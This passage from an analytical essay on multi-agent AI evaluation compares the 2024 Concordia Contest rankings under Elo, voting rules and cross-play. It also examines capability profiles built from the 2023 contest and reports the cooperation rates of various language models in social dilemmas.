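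Voting rules also don't settle which scenarios to include. Prosocial OPRE beats OPRE by four to three in Clean Up, but they tie without the universalization scenario. Clone consistency protects the ranking against copies of agents but not copies of scenarios, so Melting Pot's seven kitchens would count as seven votes even though they may all test the same skill. *Active Evaluation* partly addresses this with a method that picks a smaller set of tasks to represent each sizeable group of tasks with similar rankings. The method can only choose from existing scenarios. On synthetic data where rankings differed strongly between tasks, it had the lowest error of the methods compared, 0.037 against 0.049 for plain averaging.

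Finally, a ballot keeps any flaws in the score it is based on. If the tester sorts agents by focal return, an agent that exploits strangers rises on every ballot where exploitation increases that return. But voting makes it easier to add a second measure. Each scenario could cast one ballot by focal return and another by background return, and the tester would not have to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other. As with the entry condition suggested earlier for contests, the second ballot should come only from scenarios where the background players are willing to cooperate.

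## The 2024 Concordia Contest ranked by five methods

The organizers of the 2024 Concordia Contest published rankings of the same agents under Elo, three voting rules and an experimental method of their own. They then had the leading agents play each other. The results show how much a ranking depends on the method and on the co-players.

### How the contest worked

Concordia is open-source software from Google DeepMind for simulating social situations in text. A program called the game master, which also uses a language model, describes the situation to each player and decides what follows from the actions the players write. The contest used five substrates:

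- **Pub Coordination:** friends try to meet in the same pub although they prefer different ones, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages while others strike.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also satisfy their own villagers.
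- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then play short games such as Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and entrants wrote only the code around it. Smith and colleagues chose a single model so that no team could win by paying for a better one. Using one model also means that differences in the ranking come from the agents' design. However, the ranking holds only for this small model, which sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output.

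The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams entered a final agent. During the development phase, teams could submit once a day and see how their agent did in public scenarios. The evaluation phase used 14 held-out scenarios, in resident and visitor mode. These had unfamiliar background players and changed the time, place or number of players, but they came from the same five substrates, so they didn't test agents on new kinds of game. Several participants still reported much lower scores in the evaluation than in development.

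The contest was meant to reward mutual gain. Its protocol proposed scoring agents by the proportion of players who cooperated, but in the contest a language model assigned each agent an individual return based on the outcome. The organizers relied on the design of the scenarios to make cooperation the best way to earn a high return. On a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum (0) to its maximum (1), the average agent scored 0.43.

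The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced that it would rank entries by average return, but the organizers used Elo. They chose it before seeing the results. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, Concordia included scripts for calculating the contest's Elo ratings by September 3, 2024, about two weeks before the development phase began.

Their reason for using Elo, that randomized settings made raw scores incomparable, is weaker than it looks. In their later analysis, Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores to each scenario's theoretical limits, described the results as directly comparable, and found that average scores ranked the agents in much the same order as Elo. Elo did have the practical advantage of counting a raw score of minus infinity as a loss in a match between two agents. Some raw scores were minus infinity, and the researchers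 had to replace them to get a useful average.

### Five rankings of the same agents

The table shows every team that reached the top five under at least one method, plus rational_agent, a baseline from the organizers. Some names are shortened. Ranks are out of 26, and an equals sign marks a tie in the published scores.

| Agent | Elo | Iterated maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Evaluation without aggregation |
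|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

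*Evaluation without aggregation*, the experimental method, treats each run of a scenario as a separate election decided by maximal lotteries, instead of first averaging an agent's runs.

The agent in2ai_megamind is in the top two under all five methods. Its Copeland score is 25, the maximum, so it beat each of the other 25 agents and was the Condorcet winner. By contrast, taehun_cgcal ranges from second to thirteenth.

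Only in2ai_megamind is in the top three under every method in Smith and colleagues' tables, and five other agents get there at least once. The tables therefore do not support their statement that the top three agents consistently emerged as the strongest under all the methods.

Some of the differences in rank mean little. In the iterated lottery, in2ai_megamind is alone in the top level. The second level has super_agent, v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. As the previous section explained, such probabilities are a poor basis for ordering agents within a level, so taehun_cgcal's fourth place is better read as a tie for second.

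Its thirteenth place under evaluation without aggregation is harder to dismiss, because 11 agents are on higher levels. A few very good runs may have raised its averages, since an agent can beat a rival on average scores and still lose to it in most single runs. Smith and colleagues did not publish the scores of individual runs, so this explanation is a guess. In the same table, fluffyagent shares the top level with four other agents, although they describe it as the sole winner under this method.

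The ranked-pairs column may be mislabelled. Ranked pairs must put a Condorcet winner alone in first place, but this column has in2ai_megamind tied with super_agent. The published scores also look like Copeland scores, because they are whole and half points that add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents. The ranked-pairs scores for the final are of a different kind, running from 0 to 125 for only six agents. The evaluation-phase column may therefore be a second Copeland count based on different ballots, perhaps single runs. It is still a usable ranking of the agents, but it is weak evidence of how ranked pairs would rank them.

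### How closely the methods agree

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then

correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The next table compares the Elo order with each of the others, first for all 26 agents and then for two smaller groups. Tied agents keep the order Smith and colleagues list them in.

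| Compared with the Elo order | All 26 agents | Elo's top ten | The six finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated maximal lotteries | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Copeland | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Evaluation without aggregation | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The methods agree closely over the whole field, mainly because they all separate the strong agents from the weak ones. Even the two that differ most, Copeland and evaluation without aggregation, have a correlation of 0.84. Agreement is much lower among Elo's top ten. Some drop is normal among agents of similar ability, but the top ten are the agents whose order matters in a contest. An organizer who reported only the correlation of 0.87 would suggest that the choice of method hardly affected the outcome.

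The organizers admitted the top five teams by Elo to the final, and each of the other four methods would have admitted a different set of five. Iterated maximal lotteries would have replaced loss_aversion_agent, which went on to finish third, with v2v_agent. Copeland would have replaced super_agent with v2v_agent. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, would have lost its place to best_option_agent under ranked pairs and to synthetic_tom under evaluation without aggregation.

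Smith and colleagues also write that taehun_cgcal was never among the top five submissions during evaluation, although they give its Elo rank as fourth in the same sentence. It was in the top five under three of the five methods.

### What the Elo gaps mean

The Elo ratings run from 1588 for in2ai_megamind to 1412 for the last agent, a modest gap. By the Elo formula, in2ai_megamind should win about 73% of its matches against the last agent and about 72% against the second-to-last, rated 1422.

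The agents from second to seventh place are within 24 points of each other, and a 24-point lead corresponds to only a 53% chance of winning, so their order is essentially undecided. The third-placed super_agent leads taehun_cgcal by 1566 to 1564, which corresponds to a 50.3% chance. The last place in the final depended on a four-point lead, 1562 for loss_aversion_agent against 1558 for best_option_agent, or a 50.6% chance. If two agents that close played only each other, it would take about 30,000 independent matches for the advantage to exceed two standard errors. Fewer would be enough in practice, because comparisons with the other agents also help to estimate the ratings.

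With gaps this small, the organizers could have admitted more teams to the final. A final with the top ten teams by Elo would have included every agent that any of the five methods ranked in its top five.

The percentages are approximate because Smith and colleagues do not explain how they formed matches. They write that Elo tracks wins and losses between pairs of agents. In the evaluation phase the entries played with background players and not with each other, so a match presumably compared two agents' scores in the same scenario. It is unclear whether a match compared single runs or averages, how many matches there were, and whether the ratings came from a full fit or running updates. Running updates can leave ratings too close to their starting value, in which case the true chances of winning would be further from 50% than the ratings imply.

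The number of entries that beat the baseline also depends on the method. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 of the 25 entries did better than the best baseline, which matches rational_agent's place in the Elo table. Under Copeland, only 13 entries rank above rational_agent. Smith and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios, and found that only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. For most of the 15 entries, the lead in the ratings could therefore be due to chance.

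### The cross-play final

*Cross-play* means testing submitted agents with each other as co-players. Smith and colleagues say in some places that five agents advanced to this stage and in others that six did. Their tables list six finalists: the top five teams by Elo and the baseline rational_agent. The team in sixth place, best_option_agent, did not take part.

| Finalist | Elo in evaluation | Elo in cross-play | Elo over both phases | Place under all three voting rules in cross-play |
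|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | **1561** | 1546 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 1526 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 1524 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 1486 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 1443 | 6 |
| in2ai_megamind | **1588** | 1433 | 1475 | 4 |

The favourite ranked last by Elo, 26 points below the baseline. The official prizes followed the cross-play order. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists taehun_cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion_agent third, and gave in2ai_megamind an honourable mention.

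Ratings are not comparable across columns because each column's ratings average 1500 over the agents in that calculation, 26 in the evaluation and six in the other two. For example, taehun_cgcal's 1561 in cross-play is relative to a much stronger group than its 1564.

The evaluation ratings imply that in2ai_megamind would win 53% of its matches against taehun_cgcal and 65% against the baseline. The cross-play ratings imply 32% and 46%.

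Iterated maximal lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs produce the same order in cross-play. They agree with Elo on the top three but put in2ai_megamind fourth and the baseline last. The Copeland scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so there are no cycles, and in2ai_megamind beat the baseline head to head. in2ai_megamind can still have a lower Elo rating than the baseline because Elo depends on the total number of wins.

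Suppose each pair plays ten matches. If in2ai_megamind beats super_agent and the baseline by 6 to 4 but loses to each of the top three by 9 to 1, it has 15 wins. If the baseline also loses to super_agent by 6 to 4 and to each of the top three by 7 to 3, it has 17 wins despite losing to every opponent. Elo therefore ranks in2ai_megamind below the baseline, but the voting rules do not.

### Changing the co-players and changing the rule

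In this contest, the new co-players in cross-play changed the order of the six finalists more than any change of ranking method did. The Elo ranking from the evaluation phase has correlations between 0.71 and 0.89 with the other methods' rankings from that phase. Its correlation is −0.14 with the Elo ranking from cross-play and 0.26 with the voting ranking from cross-play.

Six agents are too few for these numbers to be precise, and one agent accounts for much of the difference. Without in2ai_megamind, the correlation between the two Elo orders rises from −0.14 to 0.50. Without it, the evaluation-phase Copeland ranking also puts the other five agents in the exact order in which they finished. With five methods to choose from and only one final, this agreement could easily be luck, so it is not a reason to prefer Copeland.

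In the evaluation phase, in2ai_megamind beat every other agent in a direct comparison, but in cross-play it beat only two of its five rivals. The smaller field cannot explain this fall, because removing the other 20 agents from the evaluation data would still leave in2ai_megamind the Condorcet winner among the six.

The fall may be related to how the agents work. According to its team, in2ai_megamind chooses one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, based on what it has observed of them. The winning agent looks for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit. In *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, the winner's laboratory, AIML-K, credits the agent's success to this combination. A strategy of countering opponents may work well against background players with fixed habits and badly against other adaptive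 agents. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by removing the choice of personality and running the agent again.

Chance may also have played a part. Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings and do not state how many times they ran each combination of finalists. Because the finalists could meet in the same episode, the organizers might also have switched to same-episode matches. These reward an agent for outscoring its partner, so the reversal would partly reflect a different measure. Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest, and the difficulties they reported included metrics such as Elo that sometimes did not fit intuitive notions of cooperation.

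A bigger cross-play stage would help separate these explanations. The organizers could have tested each finalist with middle-ranked entries as well as the other finalists, running every combination several times. If in2ai_megamind lost only to the strongest agents, its approach would have a specific weakness, but if it lost to submitted agents in general, its results with the background players were a poor guide to how it would do with other entrants' agents.

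Cross-play has limits too as a way of choosing a winner. The finalists' scores depend on which other agents qualified, and that depends on the rule for the first phase. If v2v_agent or synthetic_tom had been in the final, the other agents would have faced different partners and might have ranked differently. The result also applies only to a population of contest entries that share one language model.

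Two of the 2024 entries tried something similar to the recognition routines that had helped leading teams in 2023. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy when it found them, and Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting copies of itself. They came 23rd and 20th by Elo, so neither team gained a winning advantage from recognition. This does not show that recognition fails in text-based games, since the rest of each agent's design may have been weak.

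### Repeating the comparison

Smith and colleagues describe their tables as reproductions or recomputed results, so the ratings may differ slightly from those the organizers had when they chose the finalists. The top five teams in the recomputed Elo table are the five that played in the final, which suggests that any differences were small.

All of these results come from one model, Gemma 2, because the organizers had a limited computing budget. Running the same 26 agents on a stronger model would show whether the ranking depends on the model. Participants often saw agents say one thing and then do another, and a more capable model might remove some of these failures. Designs that helped mainly by working around them would then lose their advantage.

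Smith and colleagues say the evaluation scripts are public and that they have provided the individual agents' code. Anyone repeating the contest should use version 1.8.9 of Concordia, which the developers released in November 2024 with updated scripts for the evaluation phase. Version 2.0.0, from July 2025, changed how agents and game masters work, so the 2024 entries would probably need rewriting to run on it. A repeat should also record the score of every run and the list of matches. Other researchers could use these records to recompute all five rankings, determine what the ranked-pairs column contains, and estimate how often in2ai_megamind would finish last by chance.

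## Whether one number can represent cooperative competence

Every method described so far produces a single ranking of the agents, which is useful in practice. An organizer has one first prize to award, and a buyer usually deploys one agent, so each has to put one agent first. A published number makes the rule behind that choice visible, so others can dispute it.

A single score also influences what researchers work on. Smith and colleagues describe the Concordia protocol as a way to tell participants what kind of agent the designers want. Using one measure in a contest makes this clear, but the 2023 contest showed that entrants also learn what they can neglect.

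Claims are also easier to refute when the measure is fixed in advance. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival, and a researcher compares the two on 16 abilities, with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement on each. If the comparisons are independent, the researcher has a 56% chance of finding at least one ability on which the new method appears better.

These are reasons to have a number, but they don't show that it measures cooperative competence. It can if one agent is at least as good as the other in every scenario, if the abilities behind the scores are correlated, or if the weights match a stated use.

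### Testing the three conditions

If agent A scores at least as high as agent B in every scenario, no set of weights can put B ahead. The contest results give little reason to expect such consistent dominance. In 2023 the top two teams did very badly in some of the four games, so other teams must have outscored them there. In the 2024 evaluation phase, in2ai_megamind beat every rival head to head, but that only required winning more comparisons than it lost against each rival, not scoring at least as high in every scenario.

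Chance makes the condition hard to observe even when it holds. If A is truly better in all 51 scenarios of the 2023 contest but has a 95% chance of coming out ahead in each, it will lead in all 51 only 7% of the time. Testers should therefore look for clear reversals and ignore narrow ones.

In a smaller example, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas under several sets of rules intended to make cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, players keep the same partner. Under reputation, they get a new partner each round and see how that partner behaved before, and an extended version also shows the records of earlier partners. Under mediation, they can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Under contracts, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The table gives average payoffs, with 0 for universal defection and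 1 for universal cooperation.

| Model | Repetition | Reputation | Extended reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
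| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Only 2 of the 15 pairs of models have the same order in all five columns. In those pairs, Claude beats GPT-4o and Qwen beats GPT-4o. Gemini without reasoning has the highest payoff under contracts and the lowest under both versions of reputation.

An average can still be meaningful if a single ability lies behind all the scores. Suppose the score of agent i in scenario j is

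sᵢⱼ = cⱼ + bⱼ aᵢ + noise

where aᵢ is the agent's ability, cⱼ sets the general level of scores in the scenario, and bⱼ, which is positive, is how much ability matters there. Apart from the noise, a weighted average of the scores is then a constant plus aᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼbⱼ, so any positive weights produce the same order. Choosing different weights would be harmless, but earlier sections showed that it can reverse a ranking.

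In the table, the rank correlation between repetition and mediation is 0.83, as one would expect if both depended on the same ability. Between contracts and reputation it is −0.77. This negative correlation may be partly noise, because there are only six models and the margins of error are wide (0.40 ± 0.12 for Qwen and 0.20 ± 0.16 for Gemini), but if the same ability determined both scores, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

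A larger study supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Rates of successful coordination ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaging the two rates would rank the models mainly by cooperation, because they differ more on it.

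Affonso also concludes that cooperativeness is independent of how hard a model bargains, since models demanded between 32% and 51% of the stakes whatever their cooperation rate. This conclusion is less convincing, because other results in the same article suggest some relation between the two. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

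When neither condition holds, a single number can still be useful for a specific question if that question determines its weights. Tewolde and colleagues report two such numbers. The first is an agent's mean payoff if it is equally likely to meet each of the six models. The second, "fitness", is a model's payoff against the population that results from 1,000 simulated steps in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more. Each score is sensible for a different population of co-players, and the rankings can differ sharply. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen was second best by mean payoff and second worst by fitness.

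The contest organizers never stated a use of this kind. Trivedi and colleagues weighted the four games equally in 2023, but those weights were not an estimate of what agents will meet. The winning score shows who won under the contest's announced rules, but it has no obvious meaning as an amount of cooperative competence.

### How a Measurement Layout works

A *capability profile* replaces the single number with separate estimates of an agent's abilities. Tešić and colleagues built such profiles for the 2023 entries with *Measurement Layouts*, statistical models that explain an agent's scores by comparing its abilities with what each scenario demands.

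They began with labels from the contest organizers, who had marked each of the 51 held-out scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. The model gives an entry one ability for each demand, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the entry is to cope when the demand is present. It also gives the entry a *base chance*, which takes the ability's place when the demand is absent. The expected score in scenario i is the product of these chances:

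expected score = Πⱼ [(1 − dᵢⱼ) ρ + dᵢⱼ θⱼ]

Here dᵢⱼ is 1 if scenario i has demand j and 0 otherwise, θⱼ is the ability for demand j, and ρ is the base chance. The symbol Π means the bracketed terms for all the demands are multiplied together.

In a model with three demands, an entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 in a scenario without demands. If the scenario demands reciprocity, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41. Because the chances multiply, an entry that is very weak at one required skill gets a low score however good it is at the others.

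Tešić and colleagues define the base chance as the probability of success when a scenario has no demands, but this does not match their equation. The equation multiplies in the base chance once for each of the seven possible demands, even when none is present, so an entry with a base chance of 0.85 has an expected score of 0.85⁷, or 0.32, in a scenario with no demands. Small differences in base chance therefore matter more than they appear to.

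The researchers rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them over blocks of five episodes, which gave most entries 16 values per scenario, or 816 in all. They then fitted the model to each entry separately, using 80% of its values, and obtained a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each ability.

Tešić and colleagues point out that a system that scores 30% in one category and 80% in another is not necessarily better at the second, because the second may be easier. Unlike plain averages by category, a layout accounts for the other demands that a scenario makes. But when it records demands only as present or absent, it cannot account for one scenario requiring much more reciprocity than another.

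### What the 2023 profiles show

The researchers reduced the 16 demands to seven. They dropped three because each appeared in exactly the same scenarios as another demand. Partner choice and ostracism matched time pressure, and sanctioning matched teaching. They dropped another six because scores were not lower in scenarios that had them, which does not fit the idea that a demand makes a scenario harder.

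The next table gives the estimates for five entries. The last two columns show the equation's result for each entry, first in a scenario with no demands and then in one that demands both convention following and reciprocity.

| Entry | Base chance | Convention following | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, both demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
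| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Team 4, entry 15 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Team 5, entry 9 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Team 11, entry 24 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Team 1 won the contest, and Trivedi and colleagues describe team 11 as a low performer. According to the model, team 1's entry should score more than twice as high as team 11's when a scenario has no demands, but no higher when it requires both skills. Tešić and colleagues found more generally that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at convention following and reciprocity. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure.

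The researchers infer that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. They suspect this applies to some of the learned agents as well as the hand-written ones.

The inference is plausible, but the base chance is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A scenario with two of the seven demands still has five factors equal to the base chance, so an entry that does well everywhere will have a high base chance too. A scenario with "no demands" has none of the seven remaining labels, but it may still have one of the six cooperation demands that the researchers dropped. Comparing the raw scores in scenarios that had none of the original 16 labels would test the inference more directly.

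The low reciprocity estimate is better supported, because the winning team's published rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma game include nothing about a partner's past behaviour. Its agents gather at least two tokens of one colour and then approach the nearest available partner. However, the low estimate may only reflect the winner's known weakness in Prisoner's Dilemma, because the layout used by Tešić and colleagues does not account for which game a scenario belongs to.

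Other labels are also open to doubt. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism mark the same scenarios, so the same estimate could be given any of the three labels. The winner's highest ability score is 0.97, for "visitor", compared with 0.5 to 0.75 for most other entries. An agent can earn such a score by adapting to its hosts or by exploiting them, and it is impossible to tell which from a profile based on focal returns.

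Tešić and colleagues write that a capability should not depend on which tasks the tester happens to use. But their choice of demands depends on the test, because they kept only the labels that went with lower scores among these entries. With stronger entries, they might have kept a different set of seven. Some labels also apply to few scenarios, which makes the estimates imprecise. For team 1's entry, the plausible range for teaching is 0.61 to 0.93.

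### Whether profiles predict better than an average

If a profile captures something the average misses, it should predict new scores better than the average does. Trivedi and colleagues tested this on eight of the 2023 entries, using an earlier layout of the profile. Its features were the four games and four labels: resident, visitor, defence and flexibility. They fitted it to 90% of each entry's 51 scenario scores, predicted the rest, and repeated this three times. They compared its predictions with those from the entry's mean and from XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many small decision trees.

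The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Entry | Plain mean | Layout | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 4, entry 16 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Team 3, entry 12 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
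| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Team 6, entry 10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 11, entry 26 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Average of the rows | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The contest report gives the plain mean's average error as 0.042, which does not match the rows in its table. With the correct figure, the layout's average error is about half the plain mean's. Much of this gain comes from team 11. Without that team, the average error is 0.046 for the plain mean and 0.028 for the layout, a reduction of 38%.

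This is good evidence that an entry's overall average leaves out something predictable about its scores. It is weaker evidence for abilities, because half of the layout's features only identify the game. A separate average for each game might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test this. XGBoost's further advantage is also hard to interpret, because it learned from all eight entries at once and could use other teams' results in similar scenarios, whereas each layout used only one entry's scores.

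The later study compared its seven-demand layout with linear regression, XGBoost and another black-box method. All of them beat the plain mean for most entries, and the black-box methods were slightly more accurate than the layout. But Tešić and colleagues apparently split the data by block of episodes, not by scenario, since the 653 values they used for fitting are not a multiple of 16. The test therefore measures how well the models predict new episodes of scenarios they were fitted on. Anyone using a profile to predict behaviour in new situations needs a test that holds back whole scenarios or, better, whole games.

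For several entries, no model predicted the test scores well. The researchers interpreted only profiles with an R² above 0.25, where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in those scores. This precaution is sensible, but it would leave a contest that relied on profiles with nothing reliable to publish about the remaining entries.

### Persuasion in the 2024 contest

Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise for the Concordia Contest and avoided one of these problems by choosing the labels before the contest began. The average score was 0.426, and scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

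In the profiles, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the organizers' baseline, rational_agent. The weakest agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These differences suggest to designers what to work on, and none of the five rankings of the same agents shows them.

The labels are again hard to separate from the games, however. Smith and colleagues labelled whole substrates, and they list persuasion for every substrate except Haggling. Unless the labels also varied between scenarios of the same substrate, being good at persuasion means the same in these data as doing well outside Haggling. Similarly, coordination, hidden information and social networks all apply only to Pub Coordination. The layout also had a separate feature for each substrate, so the scores alone could not have determined how much of an agent's success was due to persuasion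 and how much to the game.

The layout predicted about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost. For some agents, all three did worse than always predicting the agent's average score. The researchers published only the profiles with an R² of at least 0.35.

Organizers could separate the effect of an ability on scores from the effect of the game by designing scenarios in pairs. For example, two versions of Haggling could differ only in whether a merchant must persuade a reluctant partner to trade at all. The difference between an agent's scores in the two versions would then be evidence about its ability to persuade.

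### Counting behaviour directly

When each move in a game is clearly cooperative or not, testers can measure some parts of an agent's profile directly instead of inferring them from scores. Affonso reports how often each model cooperates after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time in the first case and 4.5% in the second. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner had cooperated (14.3%) than after its partner had defected (22.2%).

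These pairs of numbers help explain why a single cooperation rate can mislead. Opus would cooperate about 71% of the time with partners who had cooperated in three quarters of the previous rounds, but 49% of the time with partners who had cooperated in half of them, even though it would respond to both in the same way. This matters for the study's comparisons because 16 models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while nine others, including Opus, played only against fixed strategies. GPT-5 Nano's rate would be low with any partners, so its place at the bottom is not in doubt.

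An average can also hide a change during the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. That drop lowers its average over the ten rounds by only about five points. Opus still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A company that wants an agent for one-off deals would care more about this difference than about the overall rates. Both models' estimates are imprecise, though, because the study ran only one trial per combination of game and opponent.

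*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) goes further by varying the situation systematically. It tests five models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which group members decide how much to give up to avoid a shared loss. It varies the size of the risk, places one model with five partners that follow fixed rules, and mixes two models in groups of six, with one model filling from one to five of the seats. The mixed groups extend the comparison of visitor and resident mode to every proportion in between. The results can show how a model's cooperation changes with the risk and its partners, which a single rate cannot.

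An advantage of direct counts is that their names describe what the tester observed. They are harder to obtain in Clean Up or a text-based negotiation, where someone first has to decide which actions are cooperative.

### Choosing a reporting format

A single score is enough to award a prize if the organizers publish the weights. For most other purposes, the score should come with at least the background return.

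Reporting results by substrate shows which agents perform unevenly, such as the top two of 2023, and requires no judgement about which abilities a scenario tests. These results are suited to comparing different agents within a substrate, but not one agent's performance across substrates, because the games differ in difficulty.

A *Pareto front* is the set of agents for which no other agent is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the section on choosing the score, the first invented team has a focal return of 9.0 and a background return of 8.0, and the second has 10.0 and 1.0. Both are on the front. A third team with returns of 8.5 and 6.0 would not be, because the first team is better on both measures. The front lets a tester discard agents without choosing weights, but it does not determine whether gaining one point of focal return is worth losing seven points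 of background return.

Fronts are most useful with two or three measures. With all five columns of the language-model table, the front excludes only GPT-4o. Fronts also ignore margins of error, so an agent can stay on the front because of a lucky result on one measure.

A full profile is the most informative format if its abilities are real, because a buyer can combine them to fit a particular use. Suppose a buyer expects some situations to demand both convention following and reciprocity, and the rest to have no demands. By the layout's estimates, the winner's entry is better if fewer than about 35% of the situations have both demands, and team 4's entry is better if more do. Nobody could work out that threshold from the two entries' overall scores.

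Given the problems with the labels, results by substrate are a safer default than an inferred profile. For the 2023 contest, each team would have nine numbers, all based on observed returns, consisting of the focal and background returns in each of four games and one overall score. Trivedi and colleagues published charts of these returns for the top 12 teams. A tester who adds a profile should publish the label of every scenario, the range of plausible values for each ability, and the prediction error on held-out scenarios. If the profile predicts no better than separate averages for each game, the averages are preferable because they need fewer assumptions.

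Whatever the format, reports on language-model agents should name the exact model version. Affonso found a cooperation rate of 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, so a company that switched from one to the other could not rely on its old results.
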